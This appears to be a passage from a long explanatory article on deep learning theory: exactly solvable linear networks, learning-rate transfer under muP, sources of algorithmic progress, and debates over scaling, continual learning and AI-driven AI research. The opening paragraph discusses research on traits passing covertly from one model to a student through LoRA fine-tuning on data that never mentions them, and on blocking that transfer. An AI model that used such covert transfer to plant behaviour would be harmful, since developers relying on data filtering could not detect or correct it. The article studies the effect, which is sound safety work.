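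The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. If that is right, the training method matters as well as the base model. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. Tan and colleagues also found early signs that inoculation prompting can block the transfer. Filtering the data for mentions of the trait would not help, since there are none, but a student with a different base model should be much less likely to acquire the trait.

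## What has the theory of deep learning explained so far?

Developers usually find out whether a training recipe works on another model by trying it. A good theory of deep learning would let them predict the result, because it would explain how training turns data into a working network. A theory of intelligence would instead explain what intelligence is and what kinds of system can have it. An engineer could predict exactly how a network's loss will fall without knowing whether the network is intelligent.

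In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, after branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. It would predict overall quantities such as the loss without following every weight, and researchers would test its predictions by experiment. They are optimistic because researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. The theory is still hard to develop because billions of weights affect one another and nobody has a good mathematical description of natural data.

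Evidence for the theory of deep learning comes from simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, limits in which networks become infinitely large, simple laws found by experiment, rules for choosing training settings, and behaviour that very different networks share.

### A network that researchers can solve exactly

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the nonlinear steps between its layers. Each layer only multiplies its input x by a table of weights W:

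$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x$$

A deep linear network can represent only linear relationships, but training it is complicated because the layers' weights multiply one another. According to Simon and colleagues, Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, with suitable data and starting weights, the training problem splits into separate parts, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs. In data about living things, a strong pattern might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate robins from canaries.

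Take a network with two layers and a pattern of strength s. If u and v are the weights that the two layers give to this pattern, the network reproduces it with strength a = uv, and the loss from it is ½(s − uv)². Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = v(s-uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u(s-uv)$$

Each weight grows at a rate that depends on the other. If they start equal, then

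$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

At first a is close to zero, so the network learns slowly even though its error is largest. Growth is then roughly exponential at a rate of 2s, so stronger patterns leave the plateau sooner. With a starting value of 0.001, the equation gives these times, in arbitrary units:

| Strength of pattern | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
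| 2 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

The network has learned 90% of the strongest pattern before it has learned 10% of the next. Smaller starting weights lengthen every plateau. A linear network with only one layer has no plateaus. If s is a pattern's strength and a is how much of it the network has learned, then da/dt = s − a, so the network has learned half of every pattern by time 0.69, however strong the pattern is. The plateaus therefore come from how the layers depend on each other, as in the equations that Zucchet's team used for attention.

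Ordinary nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. The deep linear network offers a plausible explanation. It learns the strongest patterns in the data first, whereas under the quanta hypothesis, models first learn the skills that help most often. But a deep linear network is very different from a language model. Researchers have solved some special cases of networks nonlinear in both their weights and inputs, but Simon and colleagues say that no general framework has emerged.

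### Infinite width, curvature and shared solutions

Extremely wide networks can be easier to analyse than narrow ones, much as the gas laws are simpler than the paths of individual molecules. With the usual starting weights, an infinitely wide network can fit its data without learning new features, because its weights and internal activations hardly change. The network does learn features if the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to the width instead of to its square root.

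A similar contrast appears in a network with only 200 neurons. When researchers multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights grew and turned towards the features it had to learn. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell but the weights barely changed.

An experimental law concerns how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Suppose a single weight is at distance x from the bottom of a valley with curvature c. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate, or step size. If η is 0.02, a curvature of 90 gives a factor of −0.8, so the weight overshoots but ends up closer to the bottom. A curvature of 110 gives −1.2, so each overshoot is larger than the last. The boundary between shrinking and growing overshoots is a curvature of 2/η, which is 100 here.

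In experiments on three kinds of network, where every update used all the training data, the greatest curvature of the loss surface rose during training until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising. Real loss surfaces are not perfect valleys, and overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Theorists cannot yet explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

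Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If many kinds of network learn the same solution, one theory may cover them all. But the amount of agreement between networks can depend on how researchers measure it, as the dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis shows.

### A learning rate for larger models

Theory has had its clearest practical effect on the choice of learning rate. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and wastes computation if it is too low. Developers can try several rates on a small model, but they can often afford to train their largest model only once. With the usual settings, the best rate changes as models get wider.

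In 2021, Yang and Hu published maximal update parameterization, or muP, a set of rules for adjusting a network's settings as its width changes. The main rule follows from a short calculation. Adam, a common training algorithm, changes each weight by roughly η at every step, however large the gradient. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If all n changes push the total in the same direction, one step changes it by an amount proportional to nη. To keep that change the same at every width, the learning rate must fall as the width rises:

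$$\eta_n = \eta_{\text{base}} \times \frac{n_{\text{base}}}{n}$$

If the best learning rate is 0.004 at a width of 256, it should be 0.004 × 256/4,096 = 0.00025 at a width of 4,096. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, looks up its values instead of adding n inputs, so its rate stays the same. muP also changes the final layer's starting weights and the scaling of attention scores.

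Many developers have used this idea. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several language models whose published recipes used versions of muP, including Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. It adds that Meta used an in-house technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and that Grok-2's configuration files suggest it used muP.

### How well does the rule hold?

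muP passed a recent test of width. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token. The widest was eight times as wide as the narrowest and had 30.7 billion weights instead of 0.6 billion. The team tried nine learning rates, and with muP the same one was best at every width. Without muP, the best rate shifted. These runs were short, at 1.3 billion tokens each.

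Longer training needs a lower learning rate, but the original rules do not specify how much lower. To estimate this, Kim's team, mostly from the Korean company Kakao, trained a model with 10.8 billion weights on about 500 billion tokens, tracked how the best rate fell, and extended the trend to 10 trillion tokens. They then used the resulting rate, 0.000385, for a model four times as wide, with 155 billion weights. Its training was stable and its scores were competitive. Trying other rates at that size would have been too expensive, so nobody knows whether 0.000385 was the best choice.

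*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) likewise found that the best rate carried over to wider models but fell in longer runs. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) reports that the best rate also changes as networks get deeper for many leading training algorithms. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) extended the rules to cover longer runs and deeper networks. By tuning separate settings for each type of layer on small models, they made training 1.32 times as fast at large scale.

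muP's predictions did not hold in some tests. In *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a learning rate tuned on a model with 150 million weights was also right for models with 380 million and 600 million. But for a model with 1.43 billion weights, the best learning rate was 30% of the predicted one.

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared muP with a formula fitted to the best learning rates of smaller models. Models with 4 and 12 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens, scored better on benchmarks with the fitted rate. After a final phase of training on higher-quality text, the smaller model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with muP. The difference is modest, and the width rule may not have caused it, because Zhou's version of muP also adjusted for longer training.

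Zhou and colleagues think newer architectures need muP less. Their models normalise some of the values used in attention, which keeps attention scores from growing with width. When they left this normalisation out of the calculation, the scores grew as muP's theory predicts.

### Does muP work for the reason its theory gives?

The calculation behind muP assumes that all the weight changes in a neuron push its total in the same direction. Kosson and colleagues measured this in language models and found that it held only briefly at the start of training. After that, the size of each update relative to the existing weights should be the same at every width, but muP makes it smaller in wider models.

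Weight decay can correct this. In the common version of Adam, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. The relative size of the updates eventually settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ). Dividing η by 16 for a wider model without changing λ therefore makes the relative updates a quarter as large. Multiplying λ by 16 as well keeps their size the same. In tests on 20 billion tokens, learning rates carried over well only with this adjustment to λ.

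muP's lower rate therefore matters mainly early in training, when it makes the first updates gentler. Kosson's team got much of the same benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, although this could need tuning and was less stable at high rates.

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) investigated which part of muP contributes most to its advantage over a simpler scheme that lowers every layer's learning rate as width increases. The two schemes differ in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations in models with up to about a billion weights. Keeping the embedding layer's learning rate constant was enough to make the simpler scheme match muP. They ran each combination with only one seed.

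Mathematical proof also came after the method was in use. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) reports no known earlier proof that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as width grows in networks with several layers. It proves this for deep linear networks. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) notes that the rate must also approach that value quickly enough relative to the model's performance, which is harder to establish when larger models train for longer.

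muP did change practice, and theorists arrived at it by asking how very wide networks learn. But its success is better evidence that theory can suggest useful rules than that theorists understand how large models train.

### Is a theory possible, and would it matter?

Simon and colleagues admit that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They also answer five arguments against pursuing it.

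One argument against a theory of deep learning is that capable researchers have tried for decades without finding one. Simon's team reply that the success of deep learning is recent, that it has given theorists many new regularities to explain, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is a good answer to the claim that a theory is impossible, but it gives little reason to expect a useful one. In the discussion below *Quick Paper Review*, a detailed online critique of the paper, the reviewer recalls that the field already had plenty of sophisticated mathematics in 2016, and that it was even less relevant than today's.

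Another argument is that theorists' models are too primitive to explain a large language model. Simon's team agree that explaining one will take a long time, but say that theories of small parts are already useful. They cite scaling laws, muP, some training algorithms and a method for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. Scaling laws are a weak example, because researchers found them by experiment.

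muP is a better example, and the critique accepts it as the main exception to a record of weak applications. The reviewer adds that simple models or experiments would have been enough to find it, and that the engineers they spoke to had not found academic theory useful for language models. The list of models that used muP suggests that those engineers' experience is not universal. But the reviewer has a point about the mathematics, since the calculation about adding n inputs is enough to give the main rule.

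Critics also say that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to capture it. Simon's team compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of behaviour to psychology. The comparison is reasonable, but it implies that learning mechanics alone will not answer most questions about behaviour. According to the critique, learning mechanics does not try to work out what algorithm a particular network has learned.

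Others think researchers need a theory of data instead. Simon's team say that both are necessary. The deep linear network supports this view, because its equations give the rate at which the network learns each pattern, but the patterns come from the data. However, the theory of data is much less developed. In *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic review, a researcher in the field reports not having found a satisfying one yet.

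The last argument is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon's team think that human experts will stay involved for some time, and that a theory people can follow would help people oversee AI systems. The point about oversight is sound, but the forecast is doubtful. Nguyen notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems can already solve research-level mathematics problems, even though they still make elementary mistakes.

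### Predictions that theory cannot yet make

The law of gravity describes both a falling apple and the Moon's orbit. Nguyen observes that few theories in deep learning apply so far beyond the cases that suggested them, and that the field's regularities usually hold only in closely related settings.

No theory can yet predict which skills a large model will gain. To use the deep linear network for this, a researcher would need to know the patterns in the training text and their strengths, and would need equations that still hold for a transformer. Learning mechanics mainly concerns overall quantities such as the loss, and scores on particular tasks are often unpredictable even when the loss is predicted well. Successful forecasts have relied on measuring the skill itself or something already known to come before it.

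Theory also cannot predict which steering method will generalise. Steering vectors rely on the assumption that features correspond to directions in a model's activations. Simon and colleagues list this as one of the assumptions that a theory should make precise, including when they fail, and they list a formal definition of "feature" as an open problem. Without that theory and definition, nobody can calculate from a training set whether a vector will have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs, or whether behaviour learned from insecure code will spread to other topics.

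The limit Armstrong's team proved applies only to the angle of a vector carried from one model to another. A small angle does not guarantee that the vector will change the second model's behaviour, so developers still have to test it on that model.

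## Does further progress need a new theory of intelligence?

Developers have kept building more capable models without a theory that tells them what to expect. Researchers disagree about how long that can continue. Their views fall into roughly four positions:

| Position | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Scale present methods | Models keep gaining abilities as developers add computation, data and reinforcement learning |
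| Improve them by many small inventions | The same performance gets steadily cheaper, and no single idea accounts for most of the saving |
| Add a missing ability, such as learning on the job | Models do well on tests but stay poor at long-running work until someone adds it |
| Replace the approach | Progress levels off well short of human ability, however much developers spend |

One person can hold more than one of these views. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the essay that supporters of scaling cite most often, yet he thinks language models lack most of what makes up intelligence.

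### The bitter lesson

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat those that relied on experts' understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical learning replaced rules about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because building in human knowledge satisfies researchers and usually helps at first, but later holds back progress.

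If another kind of network made better use of computation than transformers do, the lesson would support switching to it.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the various methods behind modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Alongside this argument, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, measured on held-out text from its own codebase.

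*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The model's typical probability for the correct next token grows by about 2% a year at the earlier rate (e^0.022 ≈ 1.02) and by about 17% a year at the later rate.

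These figures are strong evidence that pretraining is still improving, as Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. They don't show that scale caused the improvement, because a chart of losses by date cannot separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, so Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports a suspicion that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured the losses. OpenAI had little held-out text, and it changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss per token. The blog's author thinks a measurement artefact is possible but unlikely.

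The same figures count against a narrow version of the scaling position, in which larger pretraining runs alone drive progress. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress then came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

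Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found something similar in open models. Among reasoning models whose base models had equal loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes more generally that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning. The scaling position therefore has to include reinforcement learning, whether that stage creates abilities or mostly makes existing ones reliable.

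### Where did the efficiency gains come from?

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as its training algorithm or the way it records word order, and measured how much computation it needed to reach the same loss.

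Most of the changes gave less than a twofold improvement. Multiplying the separate gains gave an expected 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older, recurrent kind of network, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold because the gains overlapped.

The team then looked at what happens as training runs grow. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the LSTM and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the transformer, where C is the amount of computation. The transformer matches an LSTM trained with C while using C/f, where

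$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The transformer's saving f is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and grows with scale if β is larger. With α at 0.08 and β at 0.10, for example, f grows as C^0.2, so a thousandfold increase in computation makes the saving about four times as large.

Gundlach's experiments suggest that the transformer does have a better exponent than the LSTM, while the changes to transformers since 2017 hardly affected it. Extending the curves to the scale of 2023 gave these savings:

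| Change | Computation saved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| The other inventions counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The savings multiply to about 3,360, so each one's share is calculated from its logarithm. The second row is the change Hoffmann's team recommended when they trained Chinchilla.

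If these estimates are right, one change of architecture, together with the growth in computation that made it effective, accounted for most of the progress in this period, and the prediction that small inventions account for most progress fails here. But the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the researchers extrapolated from their results to training runs of about 10²² arithmetic operations. A small error in an exponent would change the estimates a lot, and better settings for the LSTM might too. Ho's estimate is also 6.5 times their total, and they did not experiment with training data.

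Data may explain part of that gap. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the model recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the 2025 dataset drew on far more of the web and used a trained classifier to select useful text.

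This result is more favourable to small inventions, since data filtering improved through many separate steps. It covers only the years after the transformer, so it does not conflict with Gundlach's. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer text as well. They also think many changes to the model were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that would not show up in experiments with small models.

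The next large saving could be hard to recognise because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an invention whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test.

### Can AI search for the improvements itself?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in November 2026 that AI systems will soon find such improvements themselves. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says that developers want recipes that measurably work and do not care about theory for its own sake, and that deep learning has advanced for a decade and a half without much new theory. An AI system that is good at well-defined problems could therefore make a lot of progress by trying ideas and measuring the results.

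Patel's main evidence is mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, needs persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Even the invention of the transformer depended partly on these strengths. Researchers knew about attention before the transformer appeared in 2017, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

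The philosopher Toby Ord had drawn a distinction in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) that limits what such results can show. Proving a statement is different from choosing which statement to prove, and both are different from opening a new field. Ord uses a calculation to show how proving differs from choosing. If a theorem takes 100 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 99 of them, and the answer adds one. There are more possible statements the length of a single journal line than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that proved statements at random would almost never reach an interesting one.

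Ord's examples of new fields include probability theory and the geometry of curved spaces. Their basic ideas could have been explained to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody had them for some two thousand years. Ord says there is very little evidence on whether AI systems can do this kind of work, partly because nobody has a good benchmark for asking the right questions, and without one it is also hard to train a model to ask them.

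Patel quotes Ord and replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. He adds that AI research depends on it less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want new concepts and developers want better models. His reply is convincing for improvements with an obvious measure of success, such as a new way to filter data. It is less convincing for a new approach to learning, because a system searching for a better way to learn first needs a definition of "better". In the Navier–Stokes case, mathematicians had stated the problem precisely long before a machine attempted it.

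Cindy Wu made a similar objection to Patel's essay, arguing that choosing a measure that a system cannot game is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, proposes several measures, including loss on held-out text, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and how soon a system trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Loss is easy to measure, but it reflected none of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. The video game and relativity tests come closer to what people mean by intelligence, but would be much slower and more expensive to use in a search.

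Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. Patel reports that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer, offers another explanation. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, the year it introduced reasoning models, while coding agents were still weak. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, may have caused both increases.

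The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss also has an ordinary explanation. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research at once and used computing power it had accumulated. Neither explanation rules out that AI contributed, but a jump in the rate of progress is weak evidence that it did when other large changes happened at the same time.

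Inventions whose benefits grow with scale would also make an automated search harder. If an idea helps only in enormous training runs, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips cannot discover its value through small experiments. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this weakens the case for runaway progress from software alone. He thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

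### Models that stop learning

Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed after training. The model can use the information in its prompt, but it starts the next conversation with the same weights. A person who takes a new job keeps learning for months, and supporters of the third position think models need to do the same.

Sutton takes this view in an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He objects to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. He and his former student Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it must keep updating. They consider synthetic training data a mistake for the same reason. According to the page's summary, Sutton says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, though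 this is an opinion rather than a measurement.

One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a network already knows, as it did in Zucchet's experiments. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used neurons during training. But the experiments he and his colleagues published in 2024 do not fully support his claim, because they mainly showed that the algorithm keeps a network able to learn new things, which is a different problem from preserving old knowledge. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn in this way.

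Other researchers see continual learning as one of several possible bottlenecks. In September 2026, Patel asked three of them what technical reason there might be if superintelligence still did not exist in 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Beren Millidge of Zyphra described a scenario in which models master every benchmark and training environment but cannot handle the ways reality differs from them, and never learn continually. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. John Schulman of Thinking Machines expected each new model to fix some weaknesses but leave others that would still limit what people could do with it.

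Patel says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor, which fits the third position's prediction. He has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. But a stronger form of the prediction has failed. Two years ago, Patel was asking why models with such wide knowledge did not connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries, and they now do so in mathematics.

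### Generalising from little experience

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main weakness is more fundamental. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student in his example practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. On this view, a model's high scores in mathematics or coding may come from a huge amount of practice on similar problems and be a poor guide to how well it would handle unfamiliar work.

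In 2019 François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. By this definition, a program that plays chess perfectly after billions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays tolerably after ten. Chollet proposed a test called ARC to measure this efficiency. Each task contains a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

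For years language models did badly on François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark, and GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025, and reasoning models then scored in the low single digits. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had passed 50%.

The prediction that systems built on language models would stay stuck on puzzles like those in ARC was wrong. The scores are weaker evidence that models now learn efficiently. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public ARC puzzles, and o3's highest score took 1,024 samples per puzzle. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, both the training and the sampling count against the system.

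In Patel's September discussion, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, raised a related worry about how far transformers trained with reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip. Improving the current design step by step can lead to a point where every small change makes it worse, even though a very different design would do much better. Nobody knows how large the gap to the best learner is. A small gap would favour the first two positions, while a large one would favour the fourth, unless AI researchers can also search among very different designs.

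### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, wants to replace the approach. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after an action:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ describes the situation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. A robot with a cup near the edge of a table could predict the result of several movements and choose one that keeps the cup from falling. LeCun wants such a model to predict an abstract description of the situation, because predicting every pixel is impossible and most of the detail does not matter.

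Part of his argument compares how much data children and language models receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 2 \text{ MB} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

The public text available for training comes to about 100 terabytes, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read without stopping. A young child has taken in about as much data through sight as the largest language models are trained on. LeCun concludes that text alone is not enough to reach human-level intelligence.

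The arithmetic is right, but raw bytes are a bad measure of useful information. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 187 megabytes a second, so about six days of it would also fill 100 terabytes, and nobody would expect it to teach as much as all public text. Most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier. If visual data could shrink a hundredfold and text eightfold without losing anything important, the child would have about 1 terabyte and the language model about 12. Those factors are only illustrative, but they reverse the comparison. People born blind also grow up as intelligent as anyone else, although they receive none of this visual data.

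A better argument for world models is that children act and see what happens, an experience that text cannot provide. Reinforcement learning with software tools gives language models some of this experience, though hardly any of it involves physical objects.

LeCun also predicted that models which write one token at a time could not produce long correct answers. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

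$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If e, the chance of a mistake at each token, is 0.1%, then an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time and one of 6,000 tokens only 0.25% of the time. This prediction has failed, since reasoning models write answers of many thousands of tokens and are more accurate than models that answer briefly. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but trained models often check their work and correct it.

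### Why the same results persuade both sides

Researchers can look at the same performance curves and disagree about whether scaling will produce general intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces this disagreement to different ideas of what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single capacity that any system can have to some degree, so they read steady improvement on many tasks as progress towards it. Pluralists think there are many separate abilities, each suited to its own setting, so they read the same curves as improvement on particular benchmarks.

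The best-known realist definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), who add up how well an agent π does in every possible environment μ:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

V is the agent's performance in an environment and w is the weight given to that environment. Suppose one system scores 0.9 at mathematics and 0.1 at housework, and another scores 0.5 at both. With equal weights they tie at 0.5. The first system scores 0.74 if mathematics gets 80% of the weight and 0.26 if housework does, while the second still scores 0.5. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and pluralists deny that any choice of weights is the right one. Realists can answer that some weightings are more reasonable than others. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the pluralist view, which is that if every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, calling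 something intelligent explains nothing.

A theory of intelligence could help settle what developers should measure, but past progress did not depend on one. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer to improve machine translation, and researchers could see that it worked without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

### What researchers expect

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Most respondents were academics, and all answered before the mathematical results of 2026. The question covered only scaling, so someone who expects success from scaling plus a few inventions could also have answered "unlikely".

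In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. A shift of 13 years in one year suggests that the exact dates deserve little weight.

Researchers still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI systems could make many years' worth of progress with a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear soon after AI automates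 AI research, so the missing abilities would delay progress only briefly.

Some of their predictions can be tested soon. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Pachocki, according to Lorica, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as that year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at the games would be most informative if someone also recorded how many hours of practice each one took. Sutskever and Chollet object to how much experience models need, and a model that wins after a million hours of play would not answer their objection.
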